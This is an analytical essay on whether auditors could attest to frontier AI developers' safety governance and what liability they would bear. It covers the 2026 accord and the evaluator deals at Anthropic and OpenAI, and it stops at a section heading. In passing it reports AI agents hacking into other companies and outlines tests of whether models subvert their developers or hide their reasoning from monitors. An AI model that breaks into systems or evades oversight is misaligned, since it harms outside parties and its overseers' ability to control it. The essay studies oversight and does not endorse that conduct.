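# Independent attestation of AI developers' safety governance, and the liability of the auditors who give it

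## What an attestation is, and what it would cover at an AI developer

In an attestation, an independent practitioner evaluates something for which another party is responsible against written criteria and reports a conclusion for others to use. The best-known similar engagement is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Accountants also attest to emissions figures, security controls and compliance with particular laws. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), promising internal safety controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

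An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety governance is the set of policies, controls, teams and board oversight through which it decides what is safe to train, use or release. Whether an independent auditor should certify that this governance works depends on exactly what the auditor would sign. So does whether any auditor would agree to do it, given what it could lose if its opinion were wrong.

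To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer has a policy that no model above a set capability level gets internet access without written approval. Suppose also that twelve of its models exceeded that level in 2026, and that one of them had internet access for nine days in March before anyone signed the approval.

### The parts of an attestation

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the attestation standards. AICPA (2026) lists those in force in February 2026 for work on companies outside the separate regime for public issuers. The international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The AICPA based its own core sections on the international standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so the definitions are nearly the same.

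An attestation has at least three parties. The responsible party is the developer, which answers for how its models get internet access. The practitioner, or auditor, does the checking and signs the report. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, such as customers, insurers, investors and perhaps a regulator. Under the IAASB's rules, the practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user, and the developer can be an intended user but not the only one. The developer may hire and pay the practitioner, but a legislature or the users could do the hiring instead. When a report will circulate among people with very different interests, the practitioner may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. That choice can affect who may later claim to have relied on the report.

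The subject matter includes both what happened to the models, the approvals and the network connections, and the developer's account of it, such as a statement that every model above the level had written approval before it went online in 2026. In an attestation proper, the developer makes that statement and the practitioner checks it. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. The AICPA added this second form to the American standards with *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020). CRI, an accounting firm, points to one of the illustrative reports that came with it, which gives an opinion on whether a daycare's safety practices follow criteria set by an educational organisation. An accountant's opinion on safety practices is therefore not new in principle.

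Criteria are the benchmarks, and they account for much of the difficulty of an attestation at an AI developer. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. The internet-access rule would probably not be reliable as it stands. It leaves open which test determines the capability level and when in training someone must run it. It also leaves open whether a model that can reach a software library through a filter has internet access, who may approve, and whether the approver must give reasons. The practitioner would have to get these points settled in writing first, because vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

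Criteria set in law, or issued by recognised expert bodies after a transparent process, are presumed suitable. Criteria that a company writes for the occasion have no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users. If only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the practitioner can report on that part alone. This is a sensible way to begin, but a developer could use it to look better than it is by commissioning a report on the one rule it follows best. Under the IAASB's guidance, practitioners therefore consider whether the company is leaving out more important matters with less favourable results.

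The practitioner needs enough evidence of appropriate quality, and that evidence will ordinarily be persuasive rather than conclusive. For the rule, it would include network logs, the file of approvals, capability test results and interviews with staff. If the developer proposes limits on access that the practitioner expects would prevent any conclusion, the practitioner must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires the engagement.

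The written report may be unfavorable. The nine-day lapse in March might lead to a qualified conclusion, which is a clean one with a stated exception. If staff broke the rule all year, the practitioner would give an adverse conclusion, and if the logs had vanished, a disclaimer, meaning no conclusion at all. The practitioner must judge whether one lapse in twelve is material. Financial auditing is only a limited guide here, because a small error in a set of accounts usually does little harm, while a single unapproved connection could do serious harm.

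### What each engagement lets its author say

| Engagement | What its author could say about the rule, if the facts allowed |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance (an "examination" in AICPA terms) | "In our opinion the developer complied with the rule, in all material respects, during 2026." |
| Limited assurance (a "review") | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer broke the rule." |
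| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared twelve approvals with the network log. Eleven came before access and one came nine days after." |
| Model evaluation | "This model scores above the capability level." |
| Certification | "The developer's management system conforms to the published standard." |
| Internal audit | To the board: "The approval process has these weaknesses." |
| Consulting | "The person who approves access should not also run the product launch." |

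When people say that an auditor certified something, they usually mean reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), a body affiliated with the AICPA, calls it "a high but not absolute level of assurance". To reach it, the practitioner works out where the developer's statement could be wrong and directs the tests there. Finding a thirteenth model whose capability nobody had measured would be much harder than comparing twelve approvals with the network log. The assurance is not absolute because practitioners test selectively and must use judgment about the evidence, and because every system of control has inherent limits.

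Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance, and its conclusion is worded as a double negative. The work must be likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, but the assurance it gives can fall anywhere from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. The practitioner therefore has to summarise the procedures so that readers can judge how much assurance they are getting. Criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, and a practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for a positive opinion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The IAASB adds that the graver the consequences of a wrong conclusion for users, the more assurance they need for the conclusion to be meaningful. This suggests that an engagement on controls against catastrophic misuse should give reasonable assurance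 or not be done at all. American standard-setters have been wary of limited assurance on controls before. *AT Section 501*, now in the archive of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, barred practitioners from accepting an engagement merely to review a company's internal control.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner agrees on the tests in advance with the client and any other parties to the arrangement, then reports the results. The report would give only the dates for the model in March. The practitioner gives no opinion on whether the rule works and is not responsible for choosing further tests when something looks odd. The AICPA counts this as one of three levels of attestation service, alongside examinations and reviews, but the IAASB does not count it as assurance. The Center for Audit Quality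 notes that the parties may agree that such procedures meet the need even where a contract uses the word "audit". So readers learn rather little from a developer's announcement that it has hired an outside auditor unless they know which type of engagement the auditor accepted.

Unlike auditors giving an attestation, outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test what a model can do and how it behaves. Their results could show that a model has passed the capability level that triggers the rule, but not whether anyone signed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from a combination of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm without being publicly released. Evaluations of single models therefore cannot support every safety claim a company makes.

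A certification body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, which covers the internet-access rule only if the standard includes it. Consultants give advice but draw no conclusion for outsiders. A consultant who designed the approval process and then attested to it would be reviewing their own work, which the accountants' ethics code lists as a threat to objectivity.

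The international standard allows competent practitioners who are not accountants to claim compliance with it if they are subject to ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants', so an evaluator could become an auditor. More likely, an accounting firm would hire AI specialists as experts and keep sole responsibility for the conclusion, however much of the technical work they did. The IAASB (2026) has amended its requirements on outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the first attestations at AI developers may well fall under the new text. The American standards are also under revision. The changes proposed in February and March 2026 would apply from June 2029 if the AICPA's board adopts them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

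### Design, operation and time

Companies use controls to bring the risks to an objective down to an acceptably low level, according to *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB. The guidance extends this idea to any activity of an organisation, including ethical conduct. The developer in the example could enforce its rule in two ways. It could rely on engineers to remember to send a form to the head of safety before they open a connection, or it could use software that blocks every connection from a model above the level until a signed approval is on file.

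A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when working as intended. The software block looks better designed than the form, which depends on busy people remembering it, but not if the head of the product team can sign their own approvals. The block is implemented if it exists and somebody has switched it on. Operating effectiveness means that it worked as designed throughout a period, whoever was on duty and however close the launch date. An auditor can examine design and operation together, or design alone. PCAOB's archived standard treated these as separate engagements, and the design-only engagement included no assertion about operation. A design-only report on the internet-access rule could therefore find no problems even if staff ignored the rule all year.

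What an attestation reveals also depends on the period it covers. A report as of 31 December would miss the lapse in March, because the model had its approval by then, but a report over the whole year would catch it. The IAASB's examples of statements open to attestation include one that a company's "governance structure conformed with XYZ criteria during the period", which is close to what supporters of safety attestation want. Auditors of financial reporting have long tested controls over a period.

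Both kinds of report describe the past, and AI companies change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor signed it may mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those stop holding. Conclusions about governance, such as who must approve internet access, may stay accurate longer than conclusions about a particular model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate assurance about a model's behaviour as quick to decay, since new ways of defeating its safeguards keep appearing, and assurance about decision rights and escalation as the most stable. These ratings are judgments with no measurements behind them, and assurance about governance would decay faster at a developer that rewrote its safety policy every few months.

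### What safety governance consists of

A developer's safety governance usually centres on a published safety framework, in which the company names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits to stronger protections once a model crosses one. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have crossed thresholds related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the developers' frameworks then called for tighter security and deployment measures. The internet-access rule would be one clause in such a framework.

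The framework depends on people and procedures to apply it. Somebody decides whether a model may be released, often with advice from a safety committee. Others can escalate a disagreement, and somebody may have the power to override an objection. Staff monitor how people use the models, record incidents, respond to them and report them upwards or outside the company, and the board oversees all of this. Gomez and colleagues sort the material into model-level, system-level and governance-level controls. The rule about internet access involves all three: a capability test on the model, a network block with its logs, and a person with authority to say no. An auditor who looked only at the signatures would miss a bad test or a block that lets traffic through.

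The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require them to hire an outside assurer. For outside assurance, developers commission model evaluations and show security credentials such as ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports (SOC 2 reports are, strictly, accountants' attestation reports on security controls). Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with developers' safety frameworks.

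Brundage and colleagues describe much the same gap with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels mean deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and regard the upper two as not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A sound opinion on one well-logged rule requires much less than that, so the scale gives no reason to delay narrow attestations.

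Internal audit is easily confused with attestation. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) notes that the term can mean either any audit carried out by a company's own staff or a specific team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board and continuously assesses how the company manages risk. Schuett argues for such a team because directors often work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and an executive whose career would gain from a launch may play down its risks. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

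Schuett cites a survey of 51 experts in which 86% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have such a team. Based on public information in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have one. Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, that the team costs money and slows things down, and that its value depends on who is in it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues were still writing for developers deciding whether and how to set one up. They lean towards a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists, partly because technical access improves assurance but also raises the risk of leaks.

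An internal auditor has continuous presence, more access, and some feel for the company's culture, which an outsider will struggle to match. But the auditor is employed by the company and reports the findings to its board, so a customer or an insurer gets no independent conclusion. Schuett treats internal and outside auditors as complements. The attestation standards are consistent with that view, since they require the outside practitioner to ask whether the company has an internal audit function and what it has found.

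### Followed, effective, or safe

People who want a developer certified may have different claims in mind. The narrowest is that the company followed its own policy, for example that each of the twelve models had written approval before it got internet access. A wider claim is that the company's controls achieve a stated objective, such as ensuring that a qualified person weighs the risk before any model able to attack outside computers goes online. The widest claim is that the models are safe.

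A company can follow its safety policy perfectly without improving safety. It could set the capability threshold so high that no model ever reaches it, or its approver could sign every request within a minute. The PCAOB's standard on compliance work, *AT Section 601*, lets a practitioner separately examine the effectiveness of a company's internal control over compliance. The practitioner may accept the engagement only with reason to believe that the subject can be evaluated reasonably consistently. Such an examination would expose an approver who signs without reading, but it would expose a useless threshold only if whoever chose the objective for the controls had made it demanding enough.

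Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define the criteria themselves, and to hold a developer to regulation and industry best practice as well as to its own policies. The accounting standards instead favour criteria from law or recognised expert bodies or, failing that, criteria that the intended users helped to select. An auditor's own criteria would protect the public better against a developer's self-serving policy, but two auditors who each wrote their own could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, which would make their opinions hard to rely on or defend in court. Published common criteria would largely resolve the disagreement, but Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still nascent.

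The claim that a model is safe is even harder to attest to, because it concerns what the model will do in future with unknown users, and evidence about the future is less objective than evidence about the past. Competent practitioners could easily disagree about what the same tests show. Attestation of safety governance therefore means an opinion that a developer followed its policy or that its controls met a stated objective. Many readers will still take it as a verdict on the models, and after a disaster some of them will look for someone to sue.

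The IAASB distinguishes the risk of signing a wrong conclusion from the practitioner's business risk of litigation and bad publicity, but the two are hard to separate for a firm deciding whether to sign. The developer that hired the auditor can sue for breach of contract if the auditor did the work badly. Others can sue in negligence for their losses if a court finds that the auditor owed them a duty of care. Investors can sue under securities law, in particular Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, when a company has included the auditor's report, with the auditor's consent, in the registration statement it files to sell securities to the public.

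## The White House Accord and the first outside evaluators

The Accord commits AI developers to outside scrutiny but leaves open whether the outside evaluator will sign an opinion that anyone could rely on or sue over. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of five other companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the phrase "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Accord applies to companies' most advanced models whether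 or not they outperform people.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also hacked into other companies.

### Four layers of controls

The American Presidency Project, an online archive, keeps a copy of the one-page text. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes passages in which each company undertakes to build "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking or reaching technical systems "in unintended ways". The rule about internet access in the earlier example would easily fit here.

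Each company also promises to empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed. The team resembles the internal audit team that Schuett recommends, but the Accord does not require it to be independent of senior management. The same people could repair a control and then judge whether it works.

Each company agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and outside reviewers, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. The signatories expect these arrangements to give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

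The promised outside check is close to a test of operating effectiveness, but the Accord doesn't specify what period it must cover. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so a company with a useless capability threshold could still pass. A company could also keep its promise by hiring an evaluator who attacks one safeguard for a week and reports what got through. The company might learn more about the safeguard this way than from a year of reading approval forms, but outsiders would get no opinion on whether the controls worked all year.

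The Accord also leaves unclear whom the assessment is for. It names only the board committee as a recipient. The assessments are meant to give customers and the public confidence, but companies do not have to share the assessments with them.

### What the Accord leaves out

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from tighter rules on who qualifies, but anyone can check this criticism against the Accord's one-page text.

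The Accord also provides no criteria. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards and best practices themselves. The accounting standards presume that criteria are suitable when they come from law or recognised expert bodies. Criteria that six companies set in private meetings would not obviously qualify, though an auditor might still accept them after testing their suitability.

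The Accord does not address the auditor's liability, which therefore depends on the contract between the developer and the auditor and on general law. The Accord also sets no penalty for a developer that breaks its promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company might be liable under ordinary laws against deception if it falsely told customers or investors that it had kept the promise, but probably not if it ignored the promise and said nothing.

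One could defend this vagueness on the grounds that rivals can agree on one page much faster than on a set of auditing standards. Zuckerberg described the result as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But until someone fills the gaps, a company's announcement that it has complied will mean little unless it also publishes the terms of the engagement.

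### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic had picked an outside assessor before the Accord existed. On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and he pledged to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Nadella welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

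On 18 September Anthropic announced that the first of these evaluators would be Accenture, the consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate models and red-team them, looking for flaws by trying to make them misbehave. It will also test safeguards and assess alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

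Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

Access like this would make a big difference to an assessment of safety governance. In the example of the model that went online in March, nine days before anyone signed the approval, an outsider who tested only the finished model would never learn of the lapse, but someone with an employee's access could find it in the network logs and ask the engineer what had happened. However, Anthropic's list of what Accenture will do consists of work on models and safeguards. The passage about verifying commitments describes what embedded evaluators in general can do. Anthropic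 says the parties are still working out many details, including whether Accenture will check that Anthropic follows its own policies.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, but the fee can't be inferred from these investment figures. The deal is non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can do similar work for other developers.

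The two companies already did a good deal of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around its Claude models, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture would also give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies launched a joint offering for corporate technology chiefs. By September 2026 Accenture was Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

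### The researchers' conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and no payment or other reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

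Accenture meets the condition on ownership, since it is a listed company that Anthropic neither owns nor governs. It fails the condition on other business. A jointly named business group and 30,000 trained staff are hard to dismiss as insignificant, although the threshold for "significant" is debatable for a company of Accenture's size. Financial auditors of US-listed companies are not allowed to have material business relationships of this sort with a client.

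Such ties can do harm even if no one pressures the evaluators. Accenture earns money by helping large companies adopt Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were failing, Accenture's consultants would have to explain that to the clients they had just sold it to. Accenture also has a reason to want problems found early, because its clients will blame it if a product it recommended goes badly wrong. But it could act on what it learned without publishing anything, so this gives it more incentive to look carefully than to report publicly.

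Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore depends less on Anthropic and could more easily survive a quarrel with it. But it would also have a conflict of interest in evaluating OpenAI, and in evaluating Anthropic's models wherever the two companies compete for the same client.

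Anthropic's announcement did not give the terms needed to tell whether Accenture meets the condition on payment. A fixed fee would meet the condition as written. But, as in financial auditing, an assessor who wants the contract renewed would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if the fee does not depend on the findings.

Anthropic concedes part of this. It says it is funding the work directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it had already proposed such funding in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. That would change who pays Accenture for the evaluation, but the joint business group would still sell Claude.

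### METR's money and its ties

Anthropic is in talks with METR, a Californian non-profit, about a different arrangement, in which METR would take part in embedded evaluation at its own expense. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, which would satisfy the researchers' condition on payment and remove the most obvious source of commercial pressure.

Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The researchers' minimum conditions do not cover such ties, but people who share friends and donors with a company's staff may give it the benefit of the doubt without noticing, and a rival developer might fear being judged too harshly. METR could address some of these concerns by disclosing the ties, and a developer could address more of them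 by using several evaluators from different backgrounds. The ties still seem a weaker source of bias than a joint sales operation, because a harsh report on Anthropic would not cost METR any revenue from Anthropic.

Evaluators who refuse the companies' money may have fewer staff and less time as a result. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing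 key details. Money was not the only constraint, since OpenAI set the length of the visits, but three people would have struggled with that much material anyway.

The science of testing is another constraint. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it is hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on evaluations, said that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many agents working together. These problems affect claims about how models will behave more than claims about what staff did, such as signing an approval nine days late, which an auditor can establish without new science.

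### Who decides what to publish

Even a well-funded evaluator is of little use to outsiders if the developer can edit the report. In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

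The companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator with an employee's access would see how the company trains its models. But to judge the risk, a reader sometimes needs the same facts that a rival would want. If an evaluator concludes that a training method gave a model a reason to hide its mistakes, anyone who wants to check that conclusion needs to know something about the method.

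Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate. It is unclear which treatment Accenture gets, because Accenture is new to embedded evaluation but bought Faculty, which was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI on model safety, according to AI Spectrum India.

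OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract between an AI developer and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

A duty of confidence would not by itself prevent an attestation. Accountants also keep their clients' secrets, and an opinion can be a few paragraphs long and contain no trade secrets. A developer's right to approve the report is much harder to accept, because the practitioner has sole responsibility for the conclusion. If the developer could block an adverse conclusion, readers could not tell whether a missing report was blocked or just delayed. An auditor would also be unwise to accept liability for a report that someone else could change.

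### OpenAI's dismissals and its four assessors

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called breaches of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was finalising contracts with safety assessors.

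The public statements do not settle which account is right, and the two may overlap, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator too much. For an outside assessment, the effect on the remaining staff matters most. Controls often fail without leaving a trace in the files, and an assessor learns of those failures only if someone mentions them. A developer could protect its secrets without silencing staff by stating in writing what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

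On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. The first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

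OpenAI says these agreements meet its commitments under the Accord, which may well be correct, given how little the Accord requires. Altman's September pledge went further, and both thezvi and Mother Jones (whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI) concluded that the agreements fall short of it. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which OpenAI staff the team may speak to. Transluce may have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has cleared in advance. METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same question, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

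Goodfire's role raises a separate difficulty. It will use its own software, which analyses what happens inside a model, to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. Much of this work helps build the model, and if Goodfire later reported on whether the monitoring worked, it would be reviewing its own product.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

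Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A financial auditor would also want to corroborate what an employee said before relying on it. But OpenAI also chooses the employees, which makes the arrangement less reassuring.

Press coverage has mostly followed Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four signatories may have made arrangements that have drawn less attention.

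### Findings, but no opinion yet

By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have issued an opinion, in the accountants' sense, on an AI developer's safety governance. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in published findings about one incident. The form of Accenture's reporting was still undecided when Anthropic announced the deal. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027.

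Apollo's assessment will nevertheless look a little like an attestation, because it sets out to test four stated claims:

- OpenAI's training gave its models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

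The claim about internal use is the easiest to imagine in an auditor's report, because it concerns the past and someone could check it against logs from a set period, although a model that hid its attempts well might leave no trace in them. The claim about detection is closest to what the Accord's signatories promised, since it concerns whether the company's monitoring would work. But it depends on how models would behave in circumstances that have not arisen, and practitioners would first have to agree on how subtle an attempt the monitoring must catch. They would also have to agree on what makes an evaluation "strong", since two competent assessors could easily judge this differently.

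None of the four claims covers controls against biological or chemical misuse, or whether managers follow OpenAI's release policy. An assessor could confirm all four even if the company's head of product had overruled the safety team every month. Apollo's work answers questions that no accountant could answer, but OpenAI would need other assessments as well before anyone could give an opinion on its safety governance as a whole.

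Public disputes so far have been about access and publication, and hardly at all about who would pay if an assessor missed something. This makes sense while assessors report only findings. An assessor that describes what it tested and what it could not see gives readers fewer grounds to claim that it vouched for the company. Liability will become a more pressing question if developers start asking assessors for opinions.

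### What auditors already sell

Accounting firms and certification bodies already issue reports and certificates that an AI developer can show its customers, but these documents were written for other purposes. The table compares three of them with the Accord's outside check.

| Product | What the assessor examines | What it leaves out of the Accord's outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Whether the company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour |
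| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation runs a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and reviews | Whether a particular safeguard stops a particular model |
| SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certification | Security controls, plus technical tests of AI agents that the assessor repeats every quarter | Decisions about training and internal use, unless the scope includes them |

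A SOC 2 report comes closest in form to what supporters of certification want. An accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's published criteria, and the "Type 2" version covers how well they operated over a period. An auditor could check the internet-access rule the same way, by sampling connections and looking for the approval behind each one. A standard SOC 2 engagement might test some of the network controls involved, because unauthorised connections are a security matter. But it would not normally cover whether the developer had measured the model's capabilities properly, and without that measurement nobody knows which models the rule applies to.

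ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is more relevant to safety governance than SOC 2 because it requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and make named people responsible for them. A certificate shows that the organisation has a system for managing AI and maintains it. The certificate's scope statement is worth reading first, because a developer could hold a valid certificate that covers the products it sells but not the research models that worry people most.

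The AICPA and AIUC jointly offer SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1. AIUC is a company that sets standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Desai describes the combination as a promising step that joins established assurance practice to technical testing. She argues more broadly that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, but that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Her firm and the AICPA's members would benefit if developers believed this. The argument is still a good one, and the Hugging Face investigation showed how much technical work may be needed before anyone can judge a control.

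Desai also warns that an assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. The warning applies to the products in the table as much as to the new evaluations. A customer who sees a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate on a developer's website could easily assume that someone has checked the controls promised in the Accord, when the assessors may have checked only password rules, job descriptions and a customer-service agent.

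## Auditors' opinions on internal control under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Auditors already give opinions on whether a company's controls work, but only the controls over its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required these opinions every year at larger companies listed in the United States, starting with the 2004 financial year. No existing engagement is closer to an opinion on an AI developer's safety governance, and researchers have had two decades to study how useful the opinions are.

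### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and did some of its internal auditing. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for other work, so a partner who refused to sign off on the accounts would have risked losing the other work as well as the audit.

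Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Ten days after the 2002 conviction, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Act a month later. It made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, limited the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit, and created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

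### Who must get an auditor's opinion

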